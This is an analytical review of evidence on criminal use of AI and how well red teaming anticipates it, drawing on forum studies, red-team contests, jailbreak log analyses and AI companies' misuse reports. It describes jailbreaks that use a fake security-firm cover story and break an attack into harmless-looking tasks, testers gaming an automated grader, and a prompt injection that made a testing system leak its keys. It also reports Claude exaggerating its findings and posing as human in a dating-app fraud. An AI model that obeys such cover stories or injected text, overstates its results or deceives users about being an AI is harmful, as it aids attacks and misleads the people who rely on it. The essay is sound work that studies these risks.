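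| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking skills and tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen card details | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

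The hacking community made 62% of the 1,102 mentions of AI, while the bank fraud and laundering communities together made eight. Those two communities first mentioned AI 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT came out.

These communities produced only 8 of the 1,102 mentions of AI, partly because they are small. At the average rate for the whole sample, they would have produced about 52. The hacking community raises that average, and at the average rate of the other communities they would have produced about 24. They therefore discussed AI about a third as often as fraudsters outside the hacking community did on average. The difference is real but smaller than it appears from the raw count.

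Only about one in a hundred posts and comments in the hacking community mentioned AI, and the subject was even rarer in the stolen-card communities. Posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts in the hacking community, but in the stolen-card communities they drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret the extra comments as an effect of novelty, which wears off as people get used to a topic.

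The pattern fits the crime script for a fraudster who poses as a supplier, in which a writing tool helps with the emails but not with collecting the money. The search may have missed some uses, because its 32 expressions include product names and technical terms but not the word "AI" on its own. A launderer's post saying "I had AI do the paperwork" would not be counted. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether AI is of little use at these stages, hasn't reached them yet, or is something fraudsters there prefer not to discuss.

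A small group also writes much of the content on Dread. The 8.8% of accounts active in at least three stages wrote 48.4% of it, so the forum reflects their interests more than those of the many people who post once and leave.

### What members don't post

The Cambridge archive covers forums that anyone can join. Professional gangs and state hackers have little reason to discuss their work there, and many ordinary offenders may have moved to private chats. Dupont and colleagues warn that even on closed forums, members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Some members there are also undercover police or security analysts, who have to post regularly to keep their cover.

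When forum members don't discuss a method, it is hard to tell whether they use it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that members stopped asking because the methods had begun to work. Yet they treat the lack of talk about AI agents running criminal servers as a sign that few people used them. Their main reason is that people normally start selling services and tutorials when a tool is useful, and they found no such market for agents on these forums. This argument is reasonable for ordinary offenders, who have often sold each other tools, but it doesn't apply to a gang that makes more money by keeping a method secret.

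Forum posts about a method don't prove that anyone uses it. Members exaggerate to impress each other or to sell something. Hughes and colleagues add that people are bad at estimating how much time a tool saves them.

Other sources describe faster change. In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, Burton (2025) agrees that criminal use of AI was at an early stage, but finds widespread evidence that it was accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and images of child sexual abuse. The findings differ partly because the sources study different kinds of crime, although Hughes and colleagues also saw romance fraudsters experiment with AI. They acknowledge that forums offer little direct insight into fraud against companies, which more professional groups carry out.

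Security companies' reports have moved in the same direction. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, published about a year after the company's first study in November 2023, found only a slight shift, with many sceptics remaining on forums. In June 2026, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Infosecurity Europe* a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, based on an account from Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, describes research from November, linked to Check Point, which found criminals using agents to run attack campaigns with some autonomy.

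*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026), published in October, is the report that most directly challenges Hughes and colleagues. Pogorelec reports that the security company Bitsight found that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool on forums and that talk about AI agents had risen by 67%. The tool runs on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a paid AI model at the key owner's expense. Hughes and colleagues expected to see this kind of product if agents became useful, and it came to light three months after their data end.

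These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to find buyers. AI agents have improved a great deal since WormGPT was for sale in 2023, so the failure of those early products is weak evidence that the new ones will fail. Evidence that buyers had used the tool to break into real networks would be more conclusive than a further rise in chatter.

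### The FortiGate break-ins

One well-documented attack shows how AI can help someone with limited skill. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a very small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker had left plans, code and victims' data unprotected on a public server, where Amazon's investigators found them.

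The firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second authentication step, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help plan the attacks and write the software that automated them. In some organisations, the attacker went on to steal the passwords of everyone on the network.

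AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but couldn't adapt when a plan failed, and usually moved on from well-defended networks. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". AWS concludes that an operation of this size would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team.

Nobody can rerun the same campaign without AI to check that conclusion. Programs for scanning the internet and guessing passwords existed long before chatbots, so some of the 600 break-ins might have happened anyway. AWS also found this attacker because of a mistake, and a more careful attacker using AI in the same way might have escaped notice. Still, the investigators had the attacker's files, which are better evidence of AI use than forum posts.

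The case partly fits what Hughes and colleagues found, because the attacker already knew how to use hacking tools. It is harder to reconcile with their view that coding assistants mostly save skilled people some time. For this attacker, AI replaced the work of several programmers, even if it didn't supply a good hacker's judgement.

A red team could overestimate such an attacker's abilities or underestimate the danger they posed. If it tested whether a model could help someone break into one well-defended network, it would be testing for persistence and ingenuity that this attacker lacked. It could also conclude from the attacker's failures against well-defended networks that the danger was small, without testing how many badly defended networks the same person could reach in five weeks.

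## What red teamers and ordinary users type into chatbots

Chat logs contain the requests people make to chatbots, whereas forum posts are second-hand evidence of them. Researchers have published millions of conversations, including two collections from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Projection would do little harm if red teamers and malicious users typed much the same things. The logs allow a rough comparison, but what red teamers type also depends on who they are and what the organisers pay for.

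### Who becomes a red teamer

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT came out. They started with the most active posters of jailbreaks on social media and asked each one to suggest others. Most worked in research or software, at employers such as Microsoft and Google, but the group also included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

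Most of these red teamers attacked models in their spare time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also wanted to warn people about the risks. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something he hadn't meant to try. Others enjoyed the attention, including one whose ChatGPT rewrite of a rap song in the style of the Canterbury Tales reached about 100,000 people. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write a scam email has no such reason to continue once the email is written.

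Some participants played games, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. These games are poor evidence of what the players expected criminals to do. The participant who described most of the games also named spam and bullying as likely harms, and others mentioned phone scams and personalised phishing. So at least some red teamers could foresee mundane abuse, even if they preferred to test something more entertaining.

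Inie and colleagues interviewed only people who shared their jailbreaks openly and said they meant no harm, so the interviews can't show how these hobbyists differ from people who jailbreak models to commit crimes.

Professional red teamers may be new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found that users received too little attention and that subtler risks to vulnerable people were discovered only after release. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, so what they test is weak evidence of their own tastes.

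Many tests reuse other people's prompts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of red-team prompts. All had a background in computing, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and 19 studied single prompts rather than longer conversations.

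Researchers who reused a collection of prompts usually also adopted its categories of harm. One paper used mostly requests for illegal advice, which seemed the most important and "most straightforward" kind. Another criticized a popular collection for repeating the same harmful actions in different words.

Twenty of the 22 treated red teaming as a search through all possible prompts for ones that break the model. Someone searching this way values a prompt that nobody would ever send as much as one that thousands of people send every day. This finding may not reflect company practice, because only three of the 16 industry practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited agreed to an interview.

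### What organisers reward

Public exercises make it easier to see how rules affect red teamers, because the organisers publish the targets and prizes. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that at DEF CON in 2023, security professionals and novices, including an 11-year-old, chose from a list of challenges and earned points on a leaderboard. The following year's event paid cash for flaws in a single model, according to *To Err is AI* by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), who helped judge it.

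*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic test of programs that check prompts and answers for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, to make AI agents take harmful actions.

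| Exercise | Scale | Time | Target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 people | 50 minutes each | Challenges on 21 topics | Points, and a graphics processor for winners |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 people | Two days | Behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation | Mostly $50 or $500 per accepted report |
| Anthropic's classifier test | About 183 active people | About 4,720 hours in total | Ten set questions | Up to $15,000 per report |
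| Agent contest, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | Four weeks | 44 harmful actions | Shares of $171,800 |

The format of the 2023 DEF CON challenge favoured quick attempts. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives totals that average about 74 messages per person, so few people can have spent long planning any one of them. The organisers based the exercise on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to their summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The challenges therefore reflected a policy document about citizens' rights rather than records of crime.

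ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions that showed faulty maths, 61% of those with false geography and 45% of those with false legal information. These rates suggest which mistakes were easy to produce, but they don't show which ones a malicious user would want.

At the 2024 event, the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically, but many hackers submitted single jailbreaks. To keep them interested, the judges introduced a $50 prize for a good single prompt. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. The change annoyed one security engineer, but it led him to write different prompts on the second day. He demonstrated broader failures and left with $2,350.

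A grand prize winner describes a similar change of direction in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. The winner began by trying to jailbreak the model, then talked to an organiser and switched to asking for advice about laws that didn't exist. The judges liked the idea but wanted 20 prompts instead of eight, so the winner wrote 12 more. On the second day the organisers began requiring English, because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Someone who read the log without knowing about these requirements might conclude that red teamers prefer English and are especially interested in nonexistent laws.

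Anthropic chose its testers more carefully, inviting 405 of 800 applicants based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. Screening for ethical judgement is sensible when testers will be looking for weapons information, but it excludes applicants whose motives resemble an attacker's. The active testers each spent roughly 26 hours on a system that would have refused about 44% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website.

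None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful testers mainly exploited the automated grading. Some reworded the questions to sound harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Someone trying to build a weapon would gain nothing from a long, useless answer, even if it scored highly.

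Payment may also have made the testers less thorough than a determined attacker. An answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with a stronger incentive might have found more powerful attacks.

The agent contest rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes, about 3% of all attempts. An offender who needs an agent to do one harmful thing has no reason to make it do 44, or to be the first to succeed.

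### Jailbreaks in two million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examines whether people who try to break a chatbot write more complex messages than people who use it normally. The study combines six public collections totaling 2,224,629 conversations.

| Collection | Conversations | Who wrote the prompts |
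|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | ChatGPT users who chose to share their conversations |
| DEF CON 2024 | 72,050 | Red-teaming participants |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| DEF CON 2023 | 6,399 | Red-teaming participants |

There were too many conversations to read, so Creo and colleagues used software to score how toxic each side of a conversation was, from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, and the attempt as successful if the chatbot's side did too. They found 36,288 successful attempts and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, and classed the other 95% of conversations as normal.

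They then aimed to draw 10,000 conversations of each type from each collection, for a total of 180,000. Some collections didn't have enough, so the final sample had 103,981. Aiming for equal numbers kept the two largest collections from dominating the sample, but it also means the sample doesn't show how common jailbreaks are.

The researchers measured the complexity of users' messages in 12 ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, how compressible the text was, and how easily a language model could predict the next word. On each measure, they compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations in pairs, for 36 comparisons in all.

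With so many messages, even a trivial difference will pass a test of statistical significance. To find out how large the differences were, they used an effect size called Cliff's delta. It pairs every message in one group with every message in the other and counts how often each scores higher:

*δ* = (pairs where the jailbreak scores higher − pairs where it scores lower) ÷ all pairs

Suppose three jailbreak messages have 10, 30 and 50 words, and three normal messages have 20, 25 and 40. There are nine ways to pair a jailbreak with a normal message. The jailbreak is longer in five pairs and shorter in four, so *δ* is (5 − 4) ÷ 9, or 0.11. It would be 1 if every jailbreak were longer than every normal message, and 0 if neither group tended to be longer.

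The 36 comparisons averaged 0.016. Ignoring ties, this is equivalent to one group scoring higher in 50.8% of pairs and lower in 49.2%.

An average can hide real differences, though, because positive and negative values cancel out. If jailbreaks were much longer than normal messages but had a much less varied vocabulary, the average could still be close to zero. The average also includes comparisons between successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, which don't involve normal conversations.

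The separate results are therefore better evidence than the average. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the difference was below 0.15, which Creo and colleagues treat as negligible. The three exceptions were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The jailbreaks were longer (0.20, meaning that the jailbreak was the longer text in about 60% of pairs), had a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16). Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so the difference in length may explain all three exceptions.

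Messages from DEF CON and ShareGPT mostly differed little from those on the general platforms. The largest differences were between the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON events, with a |*δ*| of 0.45 for length and 0.39 for compression. These were larger than the differences between jailbreaks and normal conversations. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2023 event as widely accessible prompt-hacking challenges and the 2024 event as an exercise in reporting flaws. The new rules may explain the differences between the events, although the chatbots and the software had also changed.

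The organisers of the 2023 event had reached a similar conclusion about complexity. In a summary that OODA Loop reproduces, they report that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting.

### Problems with using toxicity to find jailbreaks

Creo and colleagues ignored users' intentions because they are hard to measure in real logs. But a toxicity score mainly detects offensive language. A fraudster who politely asks for a fluent email about a supplier's new bank account would count as a normal user. Someone who swears at a chatbot because it got a recipe wrong could count as attempting a jailbreak, and the attempt could count as successful if the chatbot swore back.

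The score would also miss much of what red teamers do. A question about an imaginary law won a grand prize at DEF CON but contains nothing toxic. The researchers read a sample of conversations from the DEF CON events and ShareGPT and found that most were things like general knowledge questions and tests of what the system could do, rather than jailbreak attempts. Some of these harmless-looking questions may have been what the organisers had asked for.

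This creates a selection effect that affects the main result. Anthropic's testers did best when they made their requests sound harmless, and a toxicity score would probably have classed those requests as normal. It is not surprising that the remaining jailbreaks look simple, because the people who wrote them didn't hide what they wanted.

Complex wording also doesn't necessarily show ingenuity. A person can paste in a long jailbreak from a website without understanding it, while an expert may need only one plain sentence to exploit an unusual weakness. The copied jailbreak would still score as more complex on at least one of the 12 measures, length.

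Creo and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how complex human jailbreaks can be, perhaps because of limits on language and thought. Part of their evidence is that none of the measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They compared the power law with the exponential and lognormal distributions, but those have no maximum either. The result suggests that extremely complex prompts were rare in these logs, but not that people can't write them.

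The logs are also old, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and only WildChat covers a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity of its users' messages stayed about the same, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. Users of those early models may have had little need for elaborate prompts. Hughes and colleagues found on forums that jailbreaks have since become shorter-lived and more elaborate, so people who get past today's safeguards may write more complicated prompts than those in these logs.

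Malicious users may be scarce in public chat logs. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let researchers collect their conversations, so someone planning a fraud had good reason to go elsewhere. ShareGPT's users chose conversations they wanted others to see.

The study is still useful evidence about people who type openly hostile things into chatbots. They rarely wrote anything elaborate, so a red teamer who spends days refining a jailbreak is probably not typical of them. The study is much weaker evidence about criminals, because nobody knows which users were criminals. It also doesn't show that professional red teamers write like everyone else, since the only organised red teamers in the data were volunteers at a convention.

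None of these interviews, contests or log studies recorded what red teamers expected malicious users to type and then checked whether those expectations were right. AI companies have newer, private logs. Anthropic sampled 5,000 conversations from its website to measure how often an improved version of its classifiers would refuse ordinary users, and found that refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A company could use such logs to compare its red teamers' prompts with prompts from accounts its investigators had linked to fraud or hacking.

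## What AI companies report about misuse of their systems

AI companies rarely let outsiders see the logs of malicious accounts, but they publish reports on misuse that they detected and tried to stop. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks of users by October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The investigators behind the reports have read the prompts, so they know what malicious users asked for, while researchers who study forums rely on what members choose to mention. The investigators also decide which cases to publish, and they tend to pick striking ones.

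### How a case comes to light

Investigators notice suspicious activity, examine what the user did, work out who is behind it if they can, and ban the accounts. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of the first signal: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help both vaccine developers and weapon makers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer had set it up to send questions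 that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic.

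Investigators then look for connections to other accounts and websites. Anthropic tied about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account because the sites used the same hosting. The account belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that published slanted news for paying clients.

Investigators can read what a user typed but often can't see what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that seemed to bring in thousands of dollars a day. That figure comes from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't verify it.

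### Translation, office work and malware

Malicious users most often use language models as everyone else does, to look things up and solve technical problems, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026). Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers who use jailbreaks and attackers who make requests a model would fulfil for anyone. The tasks it lists include drafting phishing emails, translating, summarising stolen data and debugging malware.

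Scammers often need help with translation more than they need a jailbreak. One network in OpenAI's February report posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from victims. In a romance scam, Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking staff, and workers produced daily reports estimating how much more they could take from each victim. At least one user who gave their occupation as "scammer" asked for tax advice.

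The Cambodian network that WhatsApp helped uncover also kept records of its workers' debts and fines. Some of its conversations mentioned escape attempts, and OpenAI warns that people in such compounds may be victims of trafficking. A red teamer who pictures a greedy fraudster would probably overlook someone writing scam messages under threat.

OpenAI says a meaningful share of malicious activity falls into a "gray zone", where the same prompt could come from an honest user. Examples include asking for the fake supplier's email to a bookkeeper and many requests from hackers, who ask for pieces of code that are harmless on their own and then assemble them elsewhere.

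Propagandists ask AI systems for clerical help as well as posts and comments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames, polish work reports and write code to automate social media logins. Few of these operations found an audience. LKM Company's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic saw little sign that real people responded to most of them. The propagandist in the Central African Republic did better because a local FM station broadcast the material every day. OpenAI found that some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, mainly because some accounts were more popular than others. A red team that grades only the text would miss the propagandist's main difficulty, which is getting people to see it.

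Anthropic's staff have published counts as well as examples of how people misuse its systems for hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had worked on malware, 65% had disguised code or files, and 56% had sought help collecting data from computers. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude to spread from one computer to others inside a network, which is called lateral movement.

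Malware is so common in these figures partly because they cover only accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues also picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so they probably left out many people who asked for one phishing email and never came back.

The reported cases vary widely in how much the AI added. Anthropic judges how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it has not measured these changes, because nobody repeated the operations without AI.

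| Who used the AI | Task | What the AI added | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language phishing group | Emails in several languages, debugging | Small savings of time | OpenAI |
| Researcher planning bird flu experiments | Data analysis, study planning, editing | Mostly clerical help | Anthropic |
| Romance scammers in Cambodia | Adverts, a chatbot receptionist, translation | Part of the staff's work | OpenAI |
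| LKM Company | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Large output, few readers | Anthropic |
| Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Most of the engineering | Anthropic |
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | The work of software engineers | Anthropic |

Even where the AI helped most, it did not supply everything. The Yemeni cell already had hardware and knew how to work with it. When a test rocket apparently failed, its members returned within hours to ask Claude why. The bird flu researcher got little help, partly because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models.

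### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described attackers who gave AI a much larger role. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

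The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to open-source hacking tools. After people chose the targets, Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it collected. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

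GTG-1002 used a simple jailbreak. The group told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company testing a client's defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Google caught another group, UNC2814, using a similar story, in which Gemini was an expert checking routers for flaws. A red teamer could invent either story in minutes. GTG-1002 put its effort into the software around the model. A red team that looked only for clever prompts would not test that software.

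Security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The company had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could check. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why the models would cooperate with these attackers when other users got refusals and invented answers. Other critics pointed out that the attackers used familiar tools and had few successful break-ins. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

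The estimate of 80% to 90% is also easy to misread because it measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. If an attack takes 100 steps and a program does 90 of them, the other 10 may be the only ones that require an expert.

Guru and colleagues later gave some support to both sides. They found that GTG-1002 had used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacks, and that dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk had used at least as many. This supported the critics' claim that the techniques were ordinary. Guru and colleagues still gave the group their highest risk score, because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for instructions.

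Google's investigators have since seen a suspected Chinese group use two other agent programs, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. Their finding makes the general description of the method more credible, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's percentage.

### Stronger cases from 2026

Anthropic's September report describes five hacking campaigns in detail. One group, whose activity fits public reports about the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until none of them flagged it. The group also tampered with hotel wifi so that guests' devices connected to its own servers, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

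This campaign weakens Allodi and colleagues' argument that attackers can be expected to reuse old exploits. If agents can rewrite malware with little effort, an attacker has less reason to put off developing new attacks.

A second set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, criminals who steal data and demand money not to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Anthropic observed that the attackers often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the AI to find the valuable data.

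A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha included two undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job. The group had AI agents take apart the software of security products, suggest possible flaws, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in one product and, in one month, collected more than a dozen possible ones in network devices. Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account of such a discovery on forums up to December 2025.

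In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and used it on at least four sites. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine of people linked to a political movement.

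The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so its traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. An attacker who uses other people's keys has less to fear from a ban than a red teamer might assume.

Google reported that criminals planning a mass attack had a script that got past two-factor authentication, the second login step after a password, in a popular tool for managing servers. The script exploited a previously unknown flaw, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password. Google may have stopped the attack before it began. Its investigators concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the script, though they didn't think the model was Gemini. The script contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, which are good evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the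 flaw.

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases are better evidence that AI lets fewer people carry out an attack than that it lets less skilled people do so. The Russian group probably had years of experience, and the Changsha students were training for this work. The activist knew enough to direct several agents and check their findings, and Anthropic doesn't establish what this person could do without AI. The ShinyHunters affiliates who didn't understand the systems they stole from are the best evidence that attacks need less skill, and the attacker behind the FortiGate break-ins is another example.

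Guru and colleagues offer broader evidence from 832 accounts, in which an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. Differences in skill therefore accounted for roughly 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). But the score measures how worried Anthropic should be, not how much damage an attacker did, and Anthropic judged both skill and risk from the same account activity.

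These attackers also didn't use Anthropic's strongest models. All the hacking campaigns in the September report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so the campaigns are a poor guide to what the same attackers could do with Fable or Mythos.

The attacker that behaved most like a red teamer was another AI developer. Several Chinese laboratories tried to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers, and they particularly wanted the hidden reasoning behind those answers. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Such systematic, inventive testing makes sense for a company that can reuse a working technique in thousands or millions of requests.

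### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism (2026), Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) that AI had added little to the attackers' abilities. He considered the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own, the only new element and thought the other steps could be done without AI. North Korean hackers had used fake job offers for years before this theft, which supports his view that the interviews needed no AI.

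If Segal is right, AI gave the hackers a new target rather than new skills. The theft still contradicts the picture of a lazy attacker who gives up after one refusal. These hackers prepared for months, as the makers of Stuxnet had, because they expected a very large reward. Their patience doesn't show that they used AI especially cleverly.

Anthropic describes another hijacking, in which a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read. The system followed them and revealed its passwords and API keys. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to it. Microsoft (2026) also warns that attackers are both using AI systems and targeting them.

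The user of an AI tool may be an honest employee, while the attacker supplies a document or web page that the tool reads. Red teamers can't find this weakness by asking a chatbot for help with a crime. They would have to test the tool with the same access to data and other systems that it has at work.

### High volume with little skill

The reported scam with the most victims involved no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI characters that claimed to be human. Users bought virtual coins to keep chatting. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 characters, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages.

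The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't. It put more ingenuity into hiding its payment system from app store operators than into its prompts.

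Streaming fraud requires even less from the AI. The fraudster uploads songs, has bots play them, and collects the royalties. An AI music generator can supply thousands of songs, so each needs only a few fake plays and none attracts attention. Making them doesn't have to violate any rule, and a safeguard that checks each song for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

The streaming service Deezer identifies AI-made tracks among its uploads, so it can measure the problem. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), it reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-made tracks were fraudulent. If that share still held, fake plays of AI-made music would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams on Deezer.

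Counting uploads alone would greatly overstate the fraud. Many people who upload AI music are presumably not fraudsters, and Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations. But even 1% of streams can be worth a lot of money on a large service. The company that made the music generator sees only a customer who wants many songs, not the fake listening that Deezer sees.

### From all misuse to the published cases

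Misuse reports have a selection effect at each stage between a crime and a published case. Suppose that 10,000 fraudsters and 100 skilled hackers use AI. In each group, 40% use a particular company's chatbot, and the rest use competitors or open-weight models. The company detects 50% of the hackers on its chatbot but only 5% of the fraudsters, because their emails look like ordinary business. It then writes up half of the hackers it caught but only 1% of the fraudsters, because their cases are much alike.

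| | Fraudsters | Hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for crime | 10,000 | 100 |
| Use this company's chatbot | 4,000 | 40 |
| Detected by the company | 200 | 20 |
| Appear in its reports | 2 | 10 |

Hackers make up 1% of the criminals but 83% of the published cases. That share also depends on how well they hide. If the hackers hid well enough that the company detected only 5% of them, it would catch two and publish one case. Readers would then see two fraudsters and one hacker, even though the mix of criminals was the same.

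To estimate the total, a reader would have to undo each stage:

total = published cases ÷ (share on the platform × share detected × share published)

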